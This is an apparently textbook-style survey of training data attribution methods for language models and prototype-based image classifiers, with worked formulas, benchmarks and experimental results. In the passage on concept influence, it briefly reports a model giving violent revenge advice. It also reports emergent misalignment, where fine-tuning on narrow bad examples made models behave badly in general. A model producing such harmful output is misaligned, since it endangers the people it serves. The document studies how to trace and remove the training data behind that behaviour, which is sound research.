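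A user can also check whether the two predictors agree on a new case without knowing the correct label. Agreement doesn't prove that the examples produced the network's answer, though, because that answer still comes from the network's own output layer. *Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) proposes a design that learns to link each prediction to supporting training examples as part of its normal operation.

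### What makes two examples similar

None of these designs explains why the examples count as similar. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the bird network's hidden representations, and the network responds mostly to feeders. A new photograph of a cardinal at a feeder has five neighbours, all cardinals at feeders. These neighbours decided the vote, so the explanation is faithful to the classifier. But a user who sees five red birds will probably conclude that the colour mattered. The classifier selects neighbours by comparing 50 hidden numbers, and showing the neighbours does not make those numbers easier to interpret.

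*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) addresses this with maps that attribute the distance between two items' representations to parts of the input. It tries the method on pairs such as two bees, a bee and a fly, or a photograph and a caption, and checks the maps with deletion and model-randomization tests. A simpler check for the bird classifier would be to paint out the feeder and see whether the neighbours change.

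The same gap limits what people can do with the examples. Su and colleagues suggest that someone could contest a decision by challenging the training data behind it, so they looked for sets of training texts whose removal would change a prediction. They found one for every test case when they used nearest neighbours, but removing enough neighbours with the winning label is bound to change the vote. The sets were also large, with a median of about 78 texts for one task and 211 for the toxicity task, more than most people could challenge one by one.

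More importantly, Su and colleagues kept the representations fixed when they removed the texts. The language model had already been fine-tuned on those texts, so they had helped determine which texts count as neighbours. Removing them and repeating the fine-tuning might give the new case different neighbours and a different label.

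## Estimating which training examples caused a prediction

An engineer can measure how a training example affected a prediction by deleting the example, retraining the network and comparing the predictions. Su and colleagues skipped the retraining, and most researchers have to do the same. Testing every photograph in the bird classifier's training set would take about 3,000 training runs, and a language model may have billions of training texts. Training data attribution methods estimate the effect with less computation. The best known is the influence function, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017.

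### Deriving the influence function

The derivation replaces deletion with a gradual change in how much the example counts. The version here follows Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*. Let z₁ to zₙ be the training examples, L(θ, zᵢ) the loss on one of them when the model's weights are θ, and θ* the weights that minimise the average loss. For the example z, define

θ_ε = the weights that minimise (1/n) Σ L(θ, zᵢ) + ε L(θ, z)

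Setting ε to 0 gives θ*. The average already includes z with a factor of 1/n, so setting ε to −1/n removes z and gives the weights of a model trained without it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

(1/n) Σ ∇L(θ_ε, zᵢ) + ε ∇L(θ_ε, z) = 0

Because the left side is always zero, its slope with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0 this means

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(θ*, z) = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Solving for the slope gives

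dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

Multiplying by −1/n estimates how the weights would change without z. Multiplying again by the gradient of the loss on a new case z′ turns this into a change in that loss:

estimated rise in the loss on z′ = (1/n) ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

A positive number means that the model would do worse on z′ without z, so z supported the prediction.

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is a model with one weight, θ, chosen to minimise the average of ½(θ − x)². The fitted value, θ*, is 4. The gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so θ initially changes at a rate of 6 as extra weight ε is placed on 10. Removing 10 means setting ε to −¼, so the influence-function formula predicts that the mean would fall by 1.5, to 2.5. The mean actually falls to 2. The formula assumes a straight line from ε = 0, but the true path, θ_ε = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), is curved. The error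 shrinks as the dataset grows, with the predicted change rising from 75% of the true change for four numbers to 99.9% for 1,000.

Estimating the change in loss instead of the change in weights adds another approximation. Removing 10 lowers the mean from 4 to 2, which raises the loss on a new case of 9 from 12.5 to 24.5, an increase of 12. The formula gives an increase of ¼ × (−5) × (−6) = 7.5. This is too small, but its positive sign correctly indicates that 10 supported the prediction for 9.

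### What breaks in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum. Engineers usually stop training a network earlier, when its loss can be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others. The Hessian H has no inverse if the curvature is zero in any direction, and the formula moves the weights the wrong way in directions where the curvature is negative. The usual fix is to replace H with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, then add a constant to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping.

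In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Juhan Bae and co-authors found that the repaired formula often matches retraining poorly but closely approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes the effect of adjusting the trained network's weights to raise the loss on z, with penalties for changing the outputs on the training data and for moving the weights far. The formula therefore estimates roughly how the prediction would change if the trained network were made to unlearn z and otherwise left as it was.

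The four numbers show how far apart the two quantities can be. With damping of 1, the formula divides by a curvature of 2 and predicts a mean of 3.25. The restrained adjustment, which minimises

½(θ − 4)² − ¼ · ½(θ − 10)² + ½(θ − 4)²

gives 3.14. Both are far from the 2 that retraining gives. Bae and co-authors argue that the adjusted quantity is still good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less clearly what someone wants who asks what caused a prediction, since an example that steered the network early in training might leave little trace in it.

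The Hessian is also too large to use directly. It is a 153,803 × 153,803 matrix for the bird classifier, with about 24 billion entries, and it has 10 quadrillion entries for a small language model with 100 million weights.

Retraining also gives results that vary from run to run. Two runs on the same data end with different weights if they start from different random weights or see the examples in a different order. Suppose this moves the probability of "cardinal" for some photograph by about 0.02 from run to run, while removing one training cardinal lowers it by 0.001 on average. A single retraining without that cardinal could easily show a rise. Removing one example at a time also misses joint effects, just as removing one feature at a time fails to identify a cause when either of two features is enough for the prediction. If the training set contains a photograph twice, deleting one copy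 changes almost nothing, so neither copy appears to influence the prediction.

### Cheaper versions of the curvature

Several popular methods keep the form of the influence function but replace H with something easier to compute. Gradient similarity omits H, so the score is the dot product or cosine of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient. To save memory, many methods first multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces it to far fewer numbers and approximately preserves dot products.

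TrackStar (Chang and co-authors, 2025) estimates the curvature from the average products of these compressed gradients. It uses the estimate to shrink the directions in which most gradients are large and then takes the cosine. TRAK (Park and co-authors, 2023) uses the gradient of the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the correct answer. If φ is the compressed gradient for one example and Φ stacks these for all training examples, its score is

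(1 − p_z) · φ_z′ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_z

apart from a little damping. The factor 1 − p_z converts the result from log-odds to the ordinary loss.

K-FAC treats each layer separately and assumes that the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The first layer of the bird classifier has 3,072 inputs and 50 outputs, so its part of the curvature matrix has about 24 billion entries. The assumption lets K-FAC replace this part with two square matrices, with 3,072 and 50 rows, that together have about 9.4 million entries. EK-FAC takes another pass through the training data to correct the amount of curvature along each main direction. Sindlinger and colleagues found that this correction did not clearly improve their results, so they used plain K-FAC.

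### Following the training run

Trajectory-based methods trace an example's effect forward from the training step that used it, so they do not need to assume that training reached a minimum of the loss. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the true effect of an example z as the change in the final loss if z had been left out of the update at step t and the rest of the run had been repeated with the same random choices. This definition covers only one run and one use of the example.

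A method called SGD-influence estimates the effect as

η_t ∇L(θ_T, z′)ᵀ [ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ] ∇L(θ_t, z)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, θ_T are the final weights, and each H is the curvature at one step. Leaving out z displaces the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, and every later step changes that displacement. With a single weight, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step shrinks it by 10%, so about 35% is left after ten steps.

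SOURCE (Bae et al., 2024) reduces the computation by dividing training into segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative through the whole run almost exactly, but needs a separate backward pass through training for each prediction. Sindlinger and colleagues left both out of their comparison because they are hard to scale to many predictions.

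Deng and colleagues measured the errors of SGD-influence by retraining. Its formula assumes that each step is proportional to the gradient, as in stochastic gradient descent, whereas most engineers now train with AdamW, an optimizer that also uses past gradients and rescales the step for each weight. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared how well each formula ranked the true effects. A rank correlation of 1 would be perfect:

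| Model and task | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

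The AdamW formula was better every time, but it still did badly at the higher learning rates. Most of the remaining error comes from treating each update as linear, and this error grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps left after the network used the example. The ranking of examples within a batch was almost perfect near the end of training, but that is little help for texts the model saw at the beginning. Deng and colleagues also give a formula that estimates the likely size of the error on each example without retraining. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, so a user could tell which results to distrust. They did not test SOURCE or MAGIC.

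### How retraining tests work

Unlike the class and subclass tests, which measure plausibility, a retraining test checks an attribution against what happens when the data change. The linear datamodeling score, from work by Andrew Ilyas, Sung Min Park and others, uses many random subsets S₁ to S_m of the training data, for example half of the examples each. The tester trains a model on each subset and records its output for the case z′. If τᵢ is the attribution score of example i, the predicted output for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. Then

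linear datamodeling score = rank correlation between the actual outputs f(z′; S_j) and the sums Σ τᵢ over S_j

averaged over several cases. A score of 1 means that the attributions put the retrained models in exactly the right order.

Applied to the mean of the four numbers, the influence function gives the scores −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 1.5. There are six subsets of two numbers:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Actual mean |
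|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | −1.25 | 1.5 |
| 1, 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | −0.75 | 2.5 |
| 1, 10 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| 2, 10 | 1 | 6 |
| 3, 10 | 1.25 | 6.5 |

The score depends only on the ranking, and the order is the same in both columns, so the score is 1 even though the same formula was wrong by half a point about removing 10. In a neural network, random variation between training runs lowers the score even for a perfect attribution, so testers average over several runs for each subset to reduce this effect.

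Retraining on random subsets is also a poor way to test the influence of repeated facts. If 50 documents state a fact, a random half of the data will almost certainly contain some of them, and the retrained model may well learn the fact every time. A more targeted test removes the examples that a method ranks highest, retrains, and measures how much worse the model does. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, ran this test on a small language model trained on books. For four generated texts, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, up to 0.6% of the training data. Their own method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model, one slightly better at producing the generated text and one slightly worse. It then ranks training passages by how much the two copies' losses differ on each passage. Removing DABGO's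 top passages raised the loss on the generated text more than removing those ranked highest by three other methods, but four texts are a small sample.

### Tracing made-up facts

When a model answers a question about a real fact, many documents could be responsible. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoid this problem by teaching a model invented facts that appear nowhere else. For their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), they fine-tune the language model Qwen3.5-4B on two tasks. In one, each fact is a function that returns the same value for every input, and the function names and values are new symbols added to the model's vocabulary. In the other, each fact is a sorting rule, such as one that sends luggage to one of two queues depending on whether it is torn.

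Another language model wrote the documents about the functions, in formats such as tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. None of the documents contains the wording of the test question. Yu and colleagues varied one property of the training data at a time, and their main experiments used 50 facts with 1 to 50 documents each. If N documents teach a fact, recall is the share of those documents that a method ranks in its top N.

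On the invented functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50 documents. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and every other gradient-based method stayed below 0.35 throughout. When Yu and colleagues added distractors (lines in the format of the test question that give the same value for a different function), TRAK's recall fell to almost zero even with one document per fact. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded a recall of 0.32.

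A method can have low recall with 50 documents even if it estimates its target well. When 49 other documents teach the same fact, removing one may change almost nothing, so a correct estimate would give each document a tiny score. TRAK divides credit among examples with similar gradients, which is probably partly why its recall declines. But a user who asks where the model learned the fact wants to see all 50 documents, and their tiny scores are easily lost in the noise of other documents' scores.

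Yu and colleagues put most of the blame on averaging. The evidence for a fact lies in a few tokens (words or pieces of words), and the usual score averages over the whole document. The ordinary loss makes this worse, because for each token

gradient of the loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

Suppose that after training the model gives the function's value a probability of 0.99 and some unimportant word a probability of 0.2. The loss multiplies the gradient for the value by 0.01 and the gradient for the word by 0.8. As the model learns a fact better, its final gradients therefore contain less information about which training examples it learned the fact from.

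They therefore drop the factor 1 − p from the gradients of the training documents and average only the highest-scoring tokens. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised the recall of the gradient dot product from 0.01 to 0.30 on functions with distractors and 50 documents each. Dropping the factor alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, all tasks and all numbers of documents, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points to recall.

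The changes improve recall, so they help find the right documents, but removing the factor 1 − p, which is part of the influence function, changes what the score estimates. Yu and colleagues checked the effect by removing the highest-ranked sentences and retraining on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of facts and the sentences that express them. With TRAK, the retrained model's accuracy fell by 8% under the old score and by 40% without the factor. With EK-FAC, making both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%. This is causal evidence for dropping the factor. The evidence for keeping only the top tokens is weaker, because doing so changed the drop in accuracy by at most six points in either direction on this benchmark. The best number of tokens to keep also differed between tasks, and choosing it requires known answers, which are unavailable outside a benchmark.

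### Retraining without a property

As a control, Sindlinger and colleagues removed a property from ordinary text instead of adding fictitious facts. They filtered the sentences with that property out of a corpus of up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained one GPT-2-style model on the full corpus and another on the rest. If only the model trained on the full corpus has the corresponding ability, the removed sentences must have taught it, at least as a group. The researchers then checked whether influence functions pick those sentences out of a sample of about five million.

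The properties were four points of English grammar and a large set of facts. One of the grammar points concerns words such as "anymore", which sound right in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". The full model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of such pairs and the filtered model in 54%, while guessing would give 50%. The facts were harder to remove. A model trained on Wikipedia had 20.5% accuracy on the facts with enough support in the text. Removing every sentence found to mention both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, lowered that accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points.

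To test attribution, they kept the cases in which the full model was right and the filtered model was wrong. They ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one, which should cancel everything the two versions share. The share of the top ten sentences that had the property reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", 51% for words like "anymore", and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts it was at most 35%. K-FAC was the most consistent method, TrackStar was the best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest.

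Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" is plausible support for preferring "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself". For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten K-FAC sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of those single mentions may be real causes, since the filter had also removed mentions of rarer names, but others look like errors of the method. About a fifth of the sentences were fragments without a verb, such as a city and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues think these ranked high because the score scales every gradient to the same length, which gives more weight to a name in a very short text.

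The retraining shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but it does not test whether any one of the top ten mattered on its own. The experiment also used only one trained model per setting, so it could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

### Why keyword search sometimes wins

BM25, a formula from search engines, is often the strongest baseline in these comparisons. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for length. It did well on CATT throughout because an invented function name is a very rare word. On reflexives in *Under the Influence*, all ten of BM25's top-ranked sentences had the property. The two versions of the test sentence differ only in "himself" or "herself", so subtracting their scores amounts to searching for the right word.

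The same subtraction makes BM25 worse on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 returns any sentence about France. BM25 matched the best influence method on one of the other properties and did worse on the rest.

Berdoz and colleagues compared BM25 with other methods using the tail-patch score. They trained the model for one more step on the passages each method selected and recorded how much the probability of the generated text changed, in either direction. On Wikipedia articles, the top BM25 passage changed it by 159%, compared with 134% for DABGO, 4% for TrackStar and 2% for a random passage. But one more step on a passage full of the same names will change the probability of the text even if the model didn't originally learn it from that passage. On the books, where shared style matters more than shared names, the top ten BM25 passages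 changed it by 103% and DABGO's by 355%.

BM25 never uses the model, so it would give the same list for a network with random weights and fails the model randomization test completely. Its success has two explanations. Shared wording gives it an advantage, which Jiao and colleagues removed by changing names, and gradient-based methods miss real causes. On CATT, the model could only have learned the functions from the documents that BM25 finds, so BM25 identifies the cause correctly there.

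A keyword search can be wrong about the cause when the model has other ways to learn a fact. The model still learned some Wikipedia facts after the sentences that mention both halves of the fact were removed from the training data. For those facts, a keyword search of the full corpus would return sentences that the model could do without. The results would show where the training data state the fact, which may be all a user needs to correct an error in the data, but not how the model came to its answer.

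### Different methods, different influences

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's hidden representations, separate text encoders and shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on five tasks and had each method score 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and task. Methods within a family often agreed to some degree, but agreement between families was low regardless of the model. The rank correlation between gradient methods and text encoders was negligible.

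Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families, compared with 50% for guessing. Gradient similarity predicted the influence function's pairwise rankings well, even though the correlation between the two methods was close to zero. They conclude that methods can agree about pairs of documents without agreeing on the full ranking. The test may overstate agreement, because it fits a separate slope for each query, so a method that ranked documents in exactly the reverse order would also pass.

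When they read the documents behind some of these scores, they found that shared prompt templates often drove the BM25 results. Their study measures agreement, so it does not show which family is most accurate. It does show, as they warn, that someone could choose a method to support a claim that a text did or did not influence a model.

Part of the disagreement may come from tying the question to one particular output. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the example of a model that answers a question about revenge with violent advice and mentions identity checks and privacy along the way. The influence function linked this answer to training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food. Their method replaces the gradient of the loss on the answer with the gradient of a concept score:

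concept influence = ∇a(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here a(x) measures how far the network's hidden representation of the text x points in a direction that represents a concept, such as "evil". For the same answer, this measure led to texts about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Concept influence has been tested on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers built four datasets that were half harmful and half harmless, ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked and retrained the model. Another language model then rated how evil the retrained model's answers were. On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest by concept influence lowered the rating more than removing those ranked highest by the ordinary influence function. On one dataset of insecure code, a model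 trained on all the examples was rated near 1 out of 100, while a model trained only on the highest-ranked examples was rated about ten times as high.

The accuracy of the ranking depends on how well the direction captures the intended trait. If the direction for "evil" partly tracks violent vocabulary, the method will rank violent texts highly even if they didn't make the model more evil.

A much faster variant, the vector filter, drops the gradients and scores each training text by how far its representation points in the concept's direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with about 1,170 seconds for concept influence. On a real collection of conversations with assistants, it gave the best result of all the methods. A model trained on only the 5% of the data that it scored as safest followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, with an evil rating of 0.8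 instead of 2.3. Like BM25, though, it measures a text's content rather than the effect of training on it. On a dataset of mathematical solutions containing mistakes, it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all, probably because mathematical mistakes don't resemble evil content.

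## Networks that classify by comparison with prototypes

If a network predicts by comparing each input with a fixed set of stored examples, nobody has to estimate which training examples mattered. Nearest-neighbour models compare whole texts or photographs, while prototype networks usually compare parts of images. A prototype is a stored representation of a training image or image part. When a prototype network classifies a bird as a cardinal, the explanation is a set of matched pairs, each showing a patch of the new photograph and the patch of a training cardinal that it looks like.

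### ProtoPNet

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. Its authors include Rudin, who argues against explaining black boxes. They trained the network on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species that most later work on prototypes also uses.

The network first passes a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels through the convolutional layers of an existing image classifier. The result is a grid of 7 × 7 vectors, each a list of 128 to 512 numbers that represents one patch of the photograph. The network also stores ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, which are vectors of the same length. For each prototype it measures the distance d to all 49 patch vectors and converts the distances into similarities:

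similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when d is 0. With natural logarithms and ε = 0.0001, a distance of 0.1 gives log(1.01/0.0101) = 4.6, and a distance of 1 gives log(2/1.0001) = 0.69. Some later papers print the formula with d instead of d², which would give 2.4 at a distance of 0.1.

The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype. A final layer computes a score for each species as a weighted sum of the 2,000 results, and the network converts the scores to probabilities. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.95 to a head prototype of its own species and 1.45 to a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow. By the formula above, these similarities correspond to distances of about 0.14 and 0.55.

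The first of three training stages adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. It rewards the network for correct answers, for placing at least one patch of each photograph close to a prototype of the same species, and for keeping all the photograph's patches far from the prototypes of other species. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training photographs of the same species. Each prototype then corresponds exactly to a real patch, which the explainer can show to a user. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the network was confident enough beforehand.

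The third stage adjusts only the final layer. Until then, each species has a weight of 1 on its own prototypes and −0.5 on those of other species. The third stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a cardinal because it doesn't have a blue jay's wing".

To show where a match occurred, the explainer enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest box around the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one box surrounds the head, which has a similarity of 6.5 to a prototype head, and another surrounds the wing, which has a similarity of 4.4 to its prototype. If both weights are 1, these two matches add 10.9 to the woodpecker's score.

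ProtoPNet was between 76.1% and 80.2% accurate on cropped photographs, depending on which convolutional layers it used. The same networks without prototypes were between 74.6% and 82.3% accurate, and adding prototypes never lowered accuracy by more than 3.5 percentage points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets together raised accuracy to 84.8%.

### What the arithmetic guarantees

A ProtoPNet's class score is a weighted sum of similarities to prototypes. Anyone with all the similarities and weights can reproduce the score exactly, so the explanation is faithful to the final steps of the computation.

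Users see a box around the head of the new bird beside a box around the head of a training bird, rather than a list of 2,000 numbers, and they conclude that the network compared the two heads. That conclusion holds only if the patch vector depends mainly on the pixels inside the box and two vectors are close for the same reasons that the patches look alike to a person. The arithmetic of the final layer guarantees neither condition. Chen and colleagues assume this link between vectors and visible content when they write that a patch vector close to a prototype means that the photograph contains a similar concept.

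Even when both conditions hold, the boxes, like a list of nearest neighbours, don't show what made the heads similar. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a method to explain ProtoPNet's learned prototypes, which would be unnecessary if the patches were sufficient explanations on their own.

### A head on a stomach, and compressed photographs

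Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches that a ProtoPNet treats as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. For the first question, they took correctly classified bird photographs and chose a prototype that the network had matched to a sensible place, such as a head prototype matched to the head. They then searched for pixel changes that would raise the prototype's similarity to some other place and lower it at the original one. They limited each pixel's change to 8/255, about 3% of its range, which people can't see.

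In their best-known example, the head prototype moved to the bird's altered stomach, where its similarity was even higher than it had been on the head. The network still named the right species. The explanation is still accurate about the computation, because the vector for the altered stomach is close to the head prototype, but the user's reading of the two boxes is now false.

To find out how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues tried it on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five most similar prototypes for each. They counted a success if they could move at least one of the five matches to a different patch. They also tried adversarial training, which trains the network on photographs that already contain harmful noise:

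| Convolutional layers | Training | Matches moved | Accuracy on normal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 99.5% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 93.0% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 27.0% | 58.8% |

Adversarial training cut the success rate by well over half but lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The success rates count any match that moves to another patch, so they overstate how often the result is as absurd as a head matched to a stomach. With ordinary training, noise designed to change the predicted species also succeeded on every photograph, so the explanations were no more fragile than the predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues call this result "not overly surprising".

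Their other experiment involved no attacker. They chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved those species' training photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the photographs came from two sources. People barely notice the difference. Three ProtoPNets trained on this mixture were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the original test photographs, roughly what one would expect if they got most birds from the 100 compressed species wrong.

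The networks had evidently learned to use traces of compression to recognise species. When the researchers removed the compression from a test photograph, its similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, and other prototypes often moved into the top ranks. Yet the explanation for a compressed photograph showed a sensible pair of matching bird parts. The wolf classifier that relied on snow had a similar fault, but here the explanation would not help anyone find the fault, because compression affects every patch and no box can single it out.

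Compressing a random half of all training photographs, regardless of species, largely fixed the accuracy problem. The three networks then scored 76% to 78% on the original photographs and about two points less on the partly compressed set. Their similarities also became more stable, though not entirely so. But engineers can apply this fix only if they know about the compression, which can't be seen in the explanations. In 2025, researchers also found ways to make the prototypes uninformative.

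### Pixels outside the box

Each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring positions, so by the last layer, the patch vector for the head in the 7 × 7 grid can depend on the background, the tail or most of the photograph. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph, they took the best-matching prototype, drew a box around the top 10% of pixels, and searched for changes outside the box that would lower the prototype's similarity as much as possible. If the similarity depended only on the pixels in the box, these changes would have no effect.

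They also trained a version of ProtoPNet to depend less on the surroundings. During training, this version processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted area blanked out, and it incurs a penalty if the two grids of similarities differ. Its training also covers random rectangles in half of the photographs with noise or grey. The results for both versions, averaged over three training runs, were:

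| Effect of changing only pixels outside the box | Ordinary ProtoPNet | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the prototype's similarity | 23.7% | 1.7% |
| Share by which the old and new boxes fail to overlap | 24.0% | 8.5% |
| Prototypes of other species that overtake it | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy before the change | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy after the change | 68.2% | 74.0% |

The remedy did not reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs, but the second pass made training take about 40% longer. Covering random rectangles without the second pass gave much of the benefit, reducing the fall in similarity to 5.0% and raising accuracy on unaltered photographs to 78.6%.

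The size of the drop also depends on the network's design. An ordinary ProtoPNet's similarity fell by only 7.0% with VGG16, whose vectors each depend on a smaller area of the photograph. The similarity of TesNet, a related network that compares vectors by direction instead of distance, fell by only 3.4% even with the original layers. These figures come from a deliberate search for harmful changes, so they show how much the surroundings can affect a match, not how much they usually do. They also don't address the compression problem, because compression alters the pixels inside the box as well.

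### How many prototypes guarantee the prediction

An explanation can also mislead by leaving out prototypes. The explainer shows only a few of the most similar ones, and the number is fixed in advance. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate the risk with a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes:

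| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, photograph A | Similarity, photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For photograph A, the network gives the emperor penguin a score of 47 and the royal penguin 115, so it predicts "royal penguin". If the explainer shows only the top prototype, the explanation is the royal's beak, with a similarity of 8. Photograph B has the same top prototype with the same similarity, but the emperor scores 137 and the royal 115, so the network predicts "emperor penguin". The two photographs therefore get the same explanation but different predictions.

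Soria and colleagues' remedy is an abductive latent explanation, a set of facts about the similarities that guarantees the predicted class. Kelly and Chockler's sufficient sets of pixels lack this guarantee. To build an explanation, Soria and colleagues list the prototypes one at a time, most similar first. After adding each one, they check whether the predicted class would still win if every unlisted similarity took the value, between zero and the lowest listed similarity, that most favours a rival class. They stop when it would.

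For photograph A, listing only the royal's beak allows the other similarities to be as high as 8. In the worst case, the emperor wins by 80 + 80 + 16 − 80 = 96 points. Adding the emperor's neck patch, which has a similarity of 3, means the remaining three similarities are at most 3. The emperor's best possible result is then 30 + 30 + 6 − 80 = −14, so the royal wins whatever the exact values, and the two prototypes form a sufficient explanation. The neck patch is included even though it counts toward the emperor, because its low similarity limits the emperor's possible score.

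Real networks need far longer lists. With this procedure, the average length was 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for car models, 78 for cat and dog breeds, and 239 out of 2,000 for bird species. Soria and colleagues conclude that showing the top ten is usually misleading, and that the size of their explanations qualifies the claim that these networks are interpretable. Lists were longer for wrong predictions than for correct ones, with 141 prototypes compared with 12 for cars, and 352 compared with 217 for birds. A very long list might therefore be a reason to distrust the prediction.

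Another method uses the distances between vectors. If a patch vector lies 0.1 from one prototype, and that prototype lies 1 from a second, the patch must lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the second. Its similarity to the second prototype is then between 0.60 and 0.80, so one measurement limits many others. The explanation consists of pairs of a patch and a prototype instead of prototypes alone. On CIFAR-10, where each photograph has only one patch vector, this method reduced the average size of an explanation from 41 to 9. On the bird photographs, a correct prediction needed 671 pairs, and a wrong one needed all 98,000.

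The lists are long partly because the proof has to cover every combination of values within the limits, including combinations that no photograph would produce. A shorter list might be enough for real birds. A list of ten prototypes can also be useful without guaranteeing the classification, as long as nobody takes it as the whole reason for the decision. But the results are evidence against the idea that a ProtoPNet decides as a birdwatcher does, by noticing a few distinctive parts.

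The length also depends on the design. In a follow-up, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways and compared them on the bird photographs:

| Network | Accuracy | Average number of prototypes that guarantee the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
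| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

PIP-Net has the shortest lists. Soria and colleagues attribute this to its final layer, where most weights are zero and none are negative, so few prototypes can affect a given class. List lengths vary a lot around the averages (the standard deviation for PIP-Net is 38), and the averages partly reflect how many prototypes each network has. ProtoPool's 67 are about 30% of its total, while PIP-Net's 18 are about 2%. The geometric version of the method ran out of time on the bird images for both TesNet and the Gaussian network.
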